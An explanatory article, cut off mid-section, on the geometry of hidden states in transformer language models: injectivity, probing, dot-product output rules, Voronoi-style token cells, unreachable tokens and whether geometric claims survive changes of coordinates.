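# Latent representation spaces in transformer language models and whether their geometry explains generalisation and failure

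## How a transformer turns text into vectors

Large language models continue a text by predicting which piece of text comes next, and nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper and three mark a point in a room, a vector of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 axes. Researchers call this space the model's representation space, or latent space.

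Researchers have found structure among the points in a transformer's latent space. Some directions correspond to properties such as sentiment or language, and some points form circles, curves or clusters. Many of these researchers argue that this geometry explains why language models generalise to inputs absent from their training data, and why they sometimes fail. Judging that claim requires knowing what the points are and how a model produces them.

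### From tokens to hidden states

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 100,352 for IBM's Granite 4.1 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 4. The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the embedding of every token in the text. These vectors are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, so "bank" starts from the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank".

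The lookup ignores word order, so the model needs another way to represent it. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Meta's Llama models rotate some of the vectors in the attention step by an angle that depends on position, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) explain in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds something to the vector at every position. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. From the vector h at each position it computes three further vectors by matrix multiplication: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position i and the key at an earlier position j gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores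 for position i into weights α that are positive and sum to one. The update is a weighted average of the values v:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

The sum excludes later positions, because the model must predict them. Real layers compute many such averages in parallel, each with its own matrices, and add up the results. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

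In a toy model with two dimensions, the embedding of "bank" is (1, 1). In "river bank", attention at the position of "bank" puts half its weight on "river", whose value vector is (1, −1), and half on "bank" itself, whose value vector is (0, 0). Attention therefore adds (0.5, −0.5) to the embedding, and the hidden state of "bank" becomes (1.5, 0.5). If "savings" has the value vector (−1, 1), the same weights in "savings bank" give "bank" the hidden state (0.5, 1.5). The same embedding has produced two hidden states, which a later layer can distinguish by which coordinate is larger.

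Real models are much bigger. According to Raschka's figures, the 30-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 has 64 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A large Meta model from October 2026 has 62 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 93 layers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, Granite produces 64,000 hidden states, or about 262 million numbers.

Researchers cannot view such a space directly, so they draw it in two dimensions. Ning and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and Llama using the two common methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and UMAP. PCA keeps the two perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and drops the rest. This can only shrink distances, so points that look far apart are far apart in the full space, but points that coincide in the picture may be far apart along the dropped directions. UMAP, a non-linear method,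 is designed to keep near neighbours close together. It does not guarantee that points far apart in the picture are far apart in the full space, and its output depends on settings the researcher chooses.

A few extreme points can also distort a plot. Ning and colleagues found that hidden states at the first position of a text are much longer than the others, which can hide the structure among the rest. Intuitions from two dimensions can mislead too, because two random directions on a page can easily be similar, whereas in 4,096 dimensions they are almost always within three degrees of a right angle.

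### Embedding, hidden state, unembedding vector

A hidden state is easy to confuse with two other vectors, usually of the same length:

| Vector | How many there are | Does the surrounding text change it? | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token embedding | One per vocabulary token | No | Supplies the starting point for a token in the text |
| Hidden state | One per position and layer, for every text | Yes | Holds the running sum to which the layers add |
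| Unembedding vector | One per vocabulary token | No | Gives a candidate next token its score when multiplied with the last hidden state |

Some models, such as Granite 4.1, use the same table for embedding and unembedding vectors. Others use two tables, so "bank" has one vector as a word in the prompt and another as a possible next word.

The idea of representing words as vectors is older than the transformer. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network that learned a vector for each word while learning to predict text. Word2vec, published in 2013 by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google, made the idea popular. It is a small network that learns to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Users generally discard the predictions and keep the vectors, which typically have 100 to 1,000 numbers each. Words that occur in similar surroundings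 end up with similar vectors, and some relations between words appear as arithmetic on their vectors. But word2vec gives each word only one vector, so the two senses of "bank" share the same one.

In 2018, ELMo and BERT changed this by computing a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. ELMo used an older type of network that processes text word by word, while BERT was a transformer. GPT-2 followed a year later, and Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that models from 2024 and 2025 still closely resemble it in structure. Some designs from late 2026 depart further from it. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, and Tencent's Hy4 keeps four running sums per position where older models keep one. For these models, "the hidden state after layer 40" is ambiguous unless one specifies the pass or the running sum. Most measurements of geometry come from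 simpler open models such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma.

In a transformer, "latent" describes the internal vectors between the input and output. The term has a narrower meaning for autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress their input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder's latent space is that compressed middle layer. A transformer instead expands each token into a vector of thousands of numbers and keeps that width through every layer, although some recent models also have compressed paths inside a layer that are called "latent". An autoencoder has to keep enough information to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token.

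### Distinct prompts, distinct hidden states

Training does not require a transformer to reconstruct its input, so one might expect it to discard much of that input. Several of its components can map different vectors to the same output. For example, the normalisation step before attention rescales vectors to a standard size, which can turn (1, 1) and (2, 2) into the same vector. It therefore seems plausible that two prompts would occasionally produce the same hidden state.

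Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a transformer gives different prompts different hidden states at the last position of the last layer. A function is injective if no two inputs share an output. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth (real-analytic) components, random starting parameters from a continuous distribution, and finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between zero and one.

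The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some parameters keep the prompts apart, for instance those that make attention put nearly all its weight on the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly initialised parameters therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same hidden state. Gradient descent does not flatten a region with volume into a set without volume, so the probability stays zero after training. The same holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are finitely many pairs and a finite union of sets without volume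 also has no volume.

Although some transformer components merge vectors, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) finds that transformers are invertible on inputs made of actual tokens. They are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors, but token inputs are isolated points, and the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues requires only that these points stay apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two identical hidden states. The smallest distance they list, in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, was a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from left to right by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state. It recovered every token of 100 test prompts in GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT needs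 the hidden states at all positions, not just the last.

How well a prompt can be recovered from hidden states depends a good deal on the search. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with a search that commits to a token only once per position. They recovered 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidates. Most failures involved common function words whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

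Two points can also be distinct but too close for a computer to separate. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that certain pairs of prompts have final hidden states that get arbitrarily close as the prompts grow. One such pair is a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, when one string of ones was a digit longer than another, the difference between their states came near the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

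Barbero and colleagues linked this crowding to behaviour. When they gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero, it started to report the last digit as a one once the row was about 300 digits long. But they measured the hidden states in Gemma and the errors in Gemini, so crowding is a likely but undemonstrated cause of the errors.

Rounding can give different prompts the same hidden state, depending on what one rounds. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) reports no such collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had seen none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, which leaves the hidden states at higher precision. Von Strauss also found that the hidden states of the prompts hardest to tell apart move closer together as prompts get longer.

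### Keeping information and using it

Even where hidden states are comfortably apart, injectivity does not tell us much about what a model can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's information theory the cipher text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a reader without the key it is worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed predictors:

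I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when given X, where surprise is −log of the probability assigned to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the same without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's quantity. If V contains only simple predictors, such as linear ones, the formula can give a value near zero even when a representation holds a great deal of information about Y. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this point about neural networks in particular. Computation can raise the formula's value, as decryption does, but it can never raise Shannon information.

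If the hidden states at every layer determine the prompt, then every layer holds the same total information about anything that follows from the prompt, so that total cannot explain why the model answers one question correctly and another wrongly. The layers differ instead in how easily later computation can extract the answer, which depends on where the hidden states lie in the vector space. Their geometry might therefore help explain why the model succeeds or fails.

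Models can hold information that their output does not reflect. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a hidden state, on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The probes used the last hidden state of a request to predict whether it needed outside information, whether it needed further processing, and whether it needed a change in the world, such as a booking. They got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests, depending on the model. The same models did substantially worse when prompted to classify the requests themselves, with four examples in the prompt.

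A probe may succeed because it learned the task itself, even if the model never did. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) partly addresses this objection with a grammatical test, using sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where Mary is the one who will leave. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe scored 1.000, while the model's own unembedding, which involves no extra training, scored 0.792, the same as the model's behaviour. This shows a gap between what a probe can extract and what the model outputs, but the perfect score still comes from a trained probe.

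Evidence from training also supports this. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many stages of training, and combined hidden states from early copies with the unembedding vectors of a later one. Hidden states from step 256 predicted the next token better with the unembedding from step 1,000 than with the one from step 256, by a large margin of 1.50 nats. The hidden states had become informative about the next token before the unembedding vectors pointed in the right directions to use that information.

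### Generalisation and failure

Generalisation is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs differ in kind from the training data. Choo and colleagues tested their probes on 320 requests with new scenarios from the 20 subject areas used in training, and on 400 requests from five areas left out of the training scenarios. Doing well on either set is generalisation, but only the 400 are out-of-distribution, and only by subject. Even this applies only to the probes' training data, because the language models' own training data almost certainly covered those subjects.

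A failure is an output that is wrong by the standard of the task, whether the input is familiar or new and whatever the hidden states contain. Gemini's miscopied digit is a failure, probably caused by the representations of two prompts being too close together. The 14-billion-parameter model's mistakes about who will leave are also failures, even though a probe could find the right answer in its hidden states every time.

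## Closeness between vectors and the choice of the next token

Many claims about representation spaces are claims that two vectors are close. Researchers measure closeness in three common ways, which can give conflicting results, and a transformer uses only one of them to pick the next token.

In the toy model above, "bank" in "river bank" ended up with the hidden state h = (1.5, 0.5). Suppose h is the output of the last layer, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (2, 0) for "water", (0, 2) for "loan" and (1, 1) for "the".

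### Dot product, cosine and distance

The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For h and "water" it is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. The Euclidean distance ‖h − u‖ is the length of the straight line between the two points. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle θ between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two identities connect the measures:

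h·u = ‖h‖ ‖u‖ cos θ

‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 h·u

If all the unembedding vectors have the same length, the three measures rank the tokens in the same order for any given h. Otherwise they can disagree, as they do when "the" becomes three times as long:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Dot product with h | Cosine with h | Distance from h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "water" | (2, 0) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
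| "loan" | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.32 | 2.12 |
| "the" | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| "the", lengthened | (3, 3) | 6 | 0.89 | 2.92 |

The short "the" is as far from h as "water", but has a lower dot product with h. The long "the" has the highest dot product of all, although it is the farthest from h and still has a lower cosine than "water".

### The output rule

Transformers score tokens by the dot product. The score of token y, its logit, is h·u_y, where u_y is its unembedding vector, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

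p(y | h) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ_z exp(h·u_z)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example, the logits of "water", "loan" and "the" are 3, 1 and 2, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Lengthening the vector for "the" raises its logit to 6 and its probability to 0.95.

Doubling the hidden state h doubles every logit, so the probabilities (with the original vector for "the") become 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. The model is more confident, but the order of the tokens is the same, whereas lengthening one unembedding vector can change the order.

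Real models normalise the last hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) sets out. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so doubling the hidden state before this step does not change the output. Some models also add a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit, though most recent ones do not.

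A common word such as "the" needs a fairly high score in almost any context, and a long unembedding vector is one way to provide it. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, studied small pre-transformer language models. Their word vectors varied widely in length but little in their angle to a reference vector, which suggests that length dominated the scores. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) also reports a strong correlation between unembedding vectors and each token's overall probability, with a small share of the dimensions accounting for most of it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so using it to compare a hidden state with unembedding vectors may discard information that the model uses to choose the next token.

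### Why similar contexts end up close together

Researchers often compare hidden states with one another, and here the output rule gives a reason to expect closeness to mean something, at least at the last layer. Training lowers −log p(y) for the token y that actually comes next. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives how log p(y) changes with the hidden state. It rises fastest in the direction

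u_y − ū

where ū is the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. In the example ū is (1.58, 0.42). If the text continues with "water", the pull on h is (0.42, −0.42). If it continues with "loan", the pull is (−1.58, 1.58), which is stronger because the model had given "loan" a low probability. Training changes the model's weights and not h itself, but this is the direction in which the loss pushes h.

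In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) write the loss for each context as a comparison between the model's distribution p and the distribution q of the tokens that followed that context in the training data. The negative gradient of this loss with respect to the hidden state is Σ (q_y − p_y) u_y, which is zero when p matches q. Every context uses the same unembedding vectors u_y, so two contexts with the same q need hidden states that produce the same probabilities.

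If two hidden states h and h′ give the same next-token probabilities, their logits can differ only by a constant that is the same for all tokens. So (h − h′)·(u_y − u_z) = 0 for every pair of tokens y and z, where u_y and u_z are their unembedding vectors. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the differences between unembedding vectors will normally span all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. Only the zero vector is then perpendicular to all of them, so h = h′. By the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, however, a trained model can bring the hidden states of different contexts close together but cannot make them equal.

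Hidden states that are far apart can give the same next-token probabilities. The three unembedding vectors of the toy model (with the original vector for "the") lie on a line, so their differences all point along (1, −1). Moving h along (1, 1) adds the same amount to every logit, so the hidden states (1.5, 0.5) and (11.5, 10.5) give identical probabilities although they are about 14 units apart. A real vocabulary probably has no direction that leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can have directions along which the unembedding vectors barely differ, and the output rule constrains h only weakly along them. Mabrok proposes a distance that depends on how much the predicted distribution changes between two hidden states, and by that measure the distance between (1.5, 0.5) and (11.5, 10.5) is zero.

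The argument also idealises the data. Most long contexts occur only once in a training set, so q puts all its probability on one token. The vectors for two passages about rivers end up close because the same weights process both passages, and the model cannot easily fit each one separately. So some of the closeness comes from how the network generalises, which the output rule does not explain.

None of this carries over to the middle layers, where the hidden state passes through more layers before it is compared with the unembedding vectors. Those later layers can pull apart states that are close together or bring together states that are far apart, so the loss does not directly reward any particular distances in the middle layers. Attention at later positions also computes its keys and values from the hidden state of "bank", so that state has to carry information that may matter ten words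 later but has no bearing on the next word.

### Angles and lengths at different depths

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured when closeness starts to track predictions in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used sets of 1,000 sequences from a corpus of Wikipedia text, some with sequences of 15 tokens and others with sequences of 500 to 600 tokens.

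At each layer, Haim and McNamee took the hidden state at the fourth position from the end of every sequence and computed the angle and the Euclidean distance between each pair. They compared these with the difference between the model's next-token distributions for the two sequences, measured by a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Angles showed no correlation with this divergence in the early layers but a clear positive correlation in roughly the last third, where hidden states at small angles tended to lead to similar predictions. For Euclidean distance, the correlation rose from negative towards zero in the late layers. Euclidean distance depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. This implies that the discrepancy comes from the lengths, which vary for reasons that have little to do with the next token.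 When they shuffled the words in each sequence, angles no longer tracked predictions consistently.

Euclidean distance did better at the final position, where every sequence had the same token, a full stop. At that position, both measures tracked predictions increasingly well in deeper layers. Differences in vector length seem to distort the comparison mainly when the hidden states belong to different tokens.

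A correlation does not show that the model uses the angles, so Haim and McNamee also changed hidden states during a run. Their main task used 144 prompts that asked, for example, which month comes four months after March. Llama got 95% of them right, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%. To steer the model from one month to another at a given layer, they subtracted the first month's average hidden state from the second's and added the difference to the hidden state. Steering at the position of the starting month, or of the number of months, shifted the answer in about the first two-thirds of the layers. Steering the last position towards a different answer worked in about the last third. Tasks with days of the week (49 prompts) and clock times (144 prompts) gave the same pattern, and the point where the effective position switched differed between tasks by at most 2.5% of the model's depth.

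They then tested direction and length separately. Replacing the direction of the last position's hidden state with the average direction for another answer, while keeping its length, shifted the answer when done in the last third of the layers. Keeping the direction but rescaling the vector to the average length for the other answer did almost nothing at any layer. Oddly, changing only the direction at the position of the starting month did little in the early layers, where adding the full difference vector had worked.

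The result for direction is stronger than the result for length. Swapping in a whole average direction was enough to change the answer in these tasks, though this does not show that the smaller differences in angle between ordinary texts also change it. The null result for length is partly due to the architecture, since each later component normalises the vector before using it. The length test may also have been weak, because all the prompts end in the same word and the average lengths for different answers may already have been nearly equal.

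Haim and McNamee suggest that the length of the last hidden state works like an inverse temperature, setting how sharp the distribution is without changing the order of the tokens. Doubling h in the toy model had this effect. In a model with a final normalisation step, though, this holds only for the vector that step outputs.

Interpreting such angles also depends on isotropy, or how evenly the hidden states spread over all directions, and on the choice of coordinates. Researchers have tried isotropy as a predictor of performance too. Xiong (2026) notes in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that a matched change to hidden states and unembedding vectors leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such a change can still alter the angles among hidden states.

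### One cell per token

The output rule also divides the space of last hidden states into regions, one for each token that can score highest. Token a scores higher than token b when h·(u_a − u_b) > 0, which puts h on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The region where a scores higher than every other token is the overlap of all these half-spaces. It is convex, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

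With the lengthened "the" vector, the toy plane splits into three wedges. The wedge for "the" spans about 127 degrees and includes every point with two positive coordinates, while the wedges for "water" and "loan" span about 117 degrees each. With the original "the" vector, "water" has the region below the diagonal h₁ = h₂, "loan" has the region above it, and "the" has no region.

If all unembedding vectors have the same length and there are no biases, each cell consists of the points that are closer to its token's vector than to any other, as Mabrok shows. This is a Voronoi diagram, like a map that assigns every house to its nearest post office. For vectors of different lengths, Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use a generalisation called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. The token that wins at h is the one with the smallest value of

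‖h − u_y/2‖² − w_y, where w_y = b_y + ‖u_y‖²/4

and b_y is the bias, if there is one. Expanding the square gives ‖h‖² − h·u_y − b_y. Since ‖h‖² is the same for all tokens, the smallest value belongs to the token with the highest logit. Each cell therefore has a centre at half the token's vector, and a weight that expands it if the vector is long. The lengthened "the" has a weight of 4.5, while "water" and "loan" have 1 each.

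Ma and Wolfinger treat each cell as a concept and use the centres and weights to find which concepts are more general. In a model without biases, their score ranks token a above token b if u_a·u_b is greater than ‖u_b‖². In Microsoft's Phi-2 model, the score was right for 73% of relations among animal terms and 88% among plant terms, with random baselines near 50%, but for only 59% among terms for mental processes. A vector's length alone can produce a high score. In the toy model, the lengthened "the" counts as more general than "water" because their dot product is 6 and the squared length of "water" is 4. General words such as "dog" are also more common than specific ones such as "poodle", so some of the accuracy could come from word frequency.

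The cell that contains a hidden state determines only which token is most likely. A state just inside the cell's boundary and one deep inside the cell have the same top token but may give it very different probabilities. This difference matters when a model samples its output instead of always choosing the most likely token.

### Tokens that can never win

The original "the" has no cell because its vector lies midway between the vectors of "water" and "loan". Demeter and colleagues proved the general case. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. In a plane it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Suppose that a token's vector u lies in the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, so that u = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ. Then for any hidden state h

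h·u = λ₁(h·u₁) + … + λₙ(h·uₙ) ≤ the largest of the h·uᵢ

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. Some other token always scores at least as high, so the token can at best tie for first place.

The logit of "the" is always the average of the logits of "water" and "loan", so the probability of "the" can never exceed one third, which it reaches only when all three logits are equal. Even if a certain phrase were always followed by "the", this model could not learn to predict that reliably. Adding a bias of 1 to the logit of "the" alone makes it the top choice wherever h₁ and h₂ differ by less than 1.

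Demeter and colleagues found thousands of trapped words in their small pre-transformer models. In one type of model, the number fell from 6,155 to 2,064 as the vectors grew from 50 to 200 numbers. In the 50-number version, the 500 trapped words that reached the highest probabilities peaked at 0.004% on average, compared with 44% for the top 500 other words. The exact counts deserve little weight because the detection method was approximate and its threshold was set separately for each model, at the lowest value that flagged at least 1,000 words.

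A token is unreachable if no hidden state gives it the highest score. An exact test checks this by looking for a hidden state that satisfies all the inequalities needed for the token to score highest. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, combined this test with a quick search and ran it on 150 public models. They found no unreachable tokens in the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had some, all from a group of 32 trained by the Helsinki NLP team. Most of those tokens were single characters or noise, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformer language models and found none. These still seem to be the broadest figures, so the evidence for the largest current models is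 indirect.

The low counts are partly due to high dimension. Grivas and colleagues generated 10,000 vectors with random coordinates and expected no unreachable ones above about 30 dimensions, because almost every point of a random cloud in a high-dimensional space is a corner of the cloud's convex hull. Trained vectors are not random, though, and some Helsinki models had unreachable tokens despite having 512 dimensions. These tokens were mostly rare ones, and training may explain why. Each training step moves a token's unembedding vector towards the current hidden state if that token comes next, and slightly away from it otherwise. The vectors of very rare tokens are almost always pushed away, so they may drift in similar directions and end up close together.

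Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough for a model to make any token its top choice, with an accurate probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. If the unembedding vectors lie on a circle, each is a corner of their convex hull, so no token is unreachable.

A low dimension does restrict the full set of probabilities, since 100,000 logits computed from 4,096 numbers cannot take arbitrary values. Recent work suggests that this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, matters little in practice. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random unembedding matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested the limit by fitting freely chosen vectors of 2,560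 numbers to observed next-token distributions. The fit came much closer to the data than even the largest trained models did. It only had to cover a sample of contexts, which is easier than a model's task, but the gap suggests that output geometry is not the main limit on these models.

A model can still fail to learn an arrangement that the geometry permits. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 576-number hidden states on a made-up language in which every text repeats a single random symbol. With 16,384 symbols, it learned to repeat the symbol. With 32,768, it often printed wrong ones, and with the largest vocabularies, up to 131,072, no learning rate they tried worked, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in training. They attribute this to the error signal losing most of its content as it passes back through the unembedding matrix, which compresses it from one number per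 vocabulary token to 576 numbers. In trained models such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this step removed 95% to 99% of the signal's size. Granite 4.1 has about 25 vocabulary tokens for every number in its hidden state, close to the 28 at which the made-up language was still learnable. If that ratio determines whether training succeeds, current models may avoid the problem.

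## What it takes for geometry to explain behaviour

At the last layer, arithmetic connects geometry to behaviour, because the position of a hidden state relative to the unembedding vectors fixes the probability of every token. Many claims about geometry go further. They concern middle layers, for which no such formula exists, or whole abilities such as reasoning or translation. Suppose someone finds that a model's middle layers place English sentences close to their Danish translations, and concludes that this is why the model translates well. The conclusion rests on four premises:

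1. The closeness belongs to the model and does not depend on the coordinates that happen to describe its hidden states.
2. Later layers use the closeness to produce the translation.
3. The closeness predicts new cases, such as which other sentences, or which other models, will translate well.
4. The closeness is not a by-product of another cause. A large amount of Danish in the training data, for instance, could produce both the closeness and the good translations.

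Each premise can fail while the other three hold, so each is a separate test. A property that fails any of them may still be useful, for example for monitoring a model, but it does not explain the behaviour.

### Changes of coordinates

In the toy model, take every hidden state, double its first coordinate and halve its second. This multiplies the hidden states by the matrix A = diag(2, 1/2). Then multiply every unembedding vector by the inverse transpose of A (the inverse with rows and columns swapped), which here halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The two changes cancel in every dot product:

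(Ah)·(A⁻ᵀu) = h·u

All logits stay the same, and so does everything the model outputs, but much of the geometry changes:

| | Original | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "bank" in "river bank" | (1.5, 0.5) | (3, 0.25) |
| "bank" in "savings bank" | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.75) |
| Unembedding vectors of "water", "loan", "the" | (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 4), (0.5, 2) |
| Logits after "river bank" | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
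| Cosine between "water" and "the" | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Cosine between the two states of "bank" | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| "the" lies midway between "water" and "loan" | Yes | Yes |

The cosine similarity between "water" and "the" depends on the coordinates. In the last row, however, "the" stays at the midpoint under any such change of coordinates, so the result that it can never be the top choice is a fact about the model.

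Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general rule. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a set of changes that one can combine and undo. Anyone making a claim about a representation should state which group of changes counts as mere redescription, and the claim must come out the same under all of them. They compare three groups, each containing the one before:

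| Changes that count as redescription | What they preserve |
| --- | --- |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector |
| The same, plus rescaling all axes by one factor | Angles between directions, nearest neighbours, effective rank |
| Any invertible matrix, plus shifts | Exact rank, subspaces and their intersections, whether a linear probe can read a feature |

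A larger group of transformations preserves fewer geometric properties, and a claim about any property it preserves is stronger. Researchers cannot pick the smallest group, because the architecture allows some changes to the weights that leave the model's function the same. If a property differs between two settings of the weights that compute the same function, it is a property of the weights, not the function.

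Normalisation limits these changes in a real transformer because it acts on a hidden state before each component reads it. RMSNorm divides each hidden state by its root mean square. Doubling one axis changes this divisor by a different factor for each hidden state, and no fixed adjustment of the weights can undo that for all of them. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, and adjusting the matrices that read and write hidden states can compensate for it. Rescaling all axes by one factor is also harmless, because the division removes the factor. In a model with RMSNorm and separate embedding and unembedding tables, the angles between hidden states therefore pass the test, while distances are fixed only up to a common scale. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average coordinate, which permits fewer rotations.

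Unembedding vectors are less constrained. Doubling the first learned factor in the final normalisation and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves all outputs unchanged. Also halving the second factor and doubling the second coordinate produces the change in the table, so the cosine between "water" and "the" can fall from 0.71 to 0.24 in a real transformer too. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector shifts all logits equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, subtracting (1, 1) from the three original vectors turns "the" into the zero vector, whose cosine with any vector is undefined. It is safer to multiply the learned factors into the unembedding vectors and then measure angles between differences, such as "water" minus "loan", because neither change affects those angles.

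Even the angles between vectors in an attention head can change without affecting what the model computes. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, restricts this to rotating and rescaling pairs of coordinates, but the rescaling can differ from pair to pair and so still alters cosines. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues propose measuring how much the attention scores change on average when one key replaces another, which gives the same result for both sets of weights.

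Coordinates also affect comparisons between probes and steering vectors, which are both lists of numbers as long as a hidden state. In the toy model, the step from "savings bank" to "river bank" is (1, −1), and a probe with the weights (1, −1) separates the two states. The cosine between the step and the probe is 1. After the change of coordinates, the step becomes (2, −0.5) and the probe becomes (0.5, −2), so their cosine falls to 0.47, although the probe separates the states just as well. A high cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on how angles are measured, even though finding either one doesn't require measuring angles.

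Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model. But if the architecture permits the angles to vary, a claim about anything beyond that training run needs evidence that the same angles recur with other random seeds.

### Readable information and used information

A successful probe does not show that any later layer uses the feature it decodes. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They converted technical drawings from a public collection into text that gave the type and measurements of every shape but left out the relations between shapes, such as "parallel" or "tangent". A probe received the hidden states for two shapes and chose their relation from eight options, including "no constraint".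 The models chose from the same options for the same pairs by completing a line of text, and the highest-scoring label counted as the answer.

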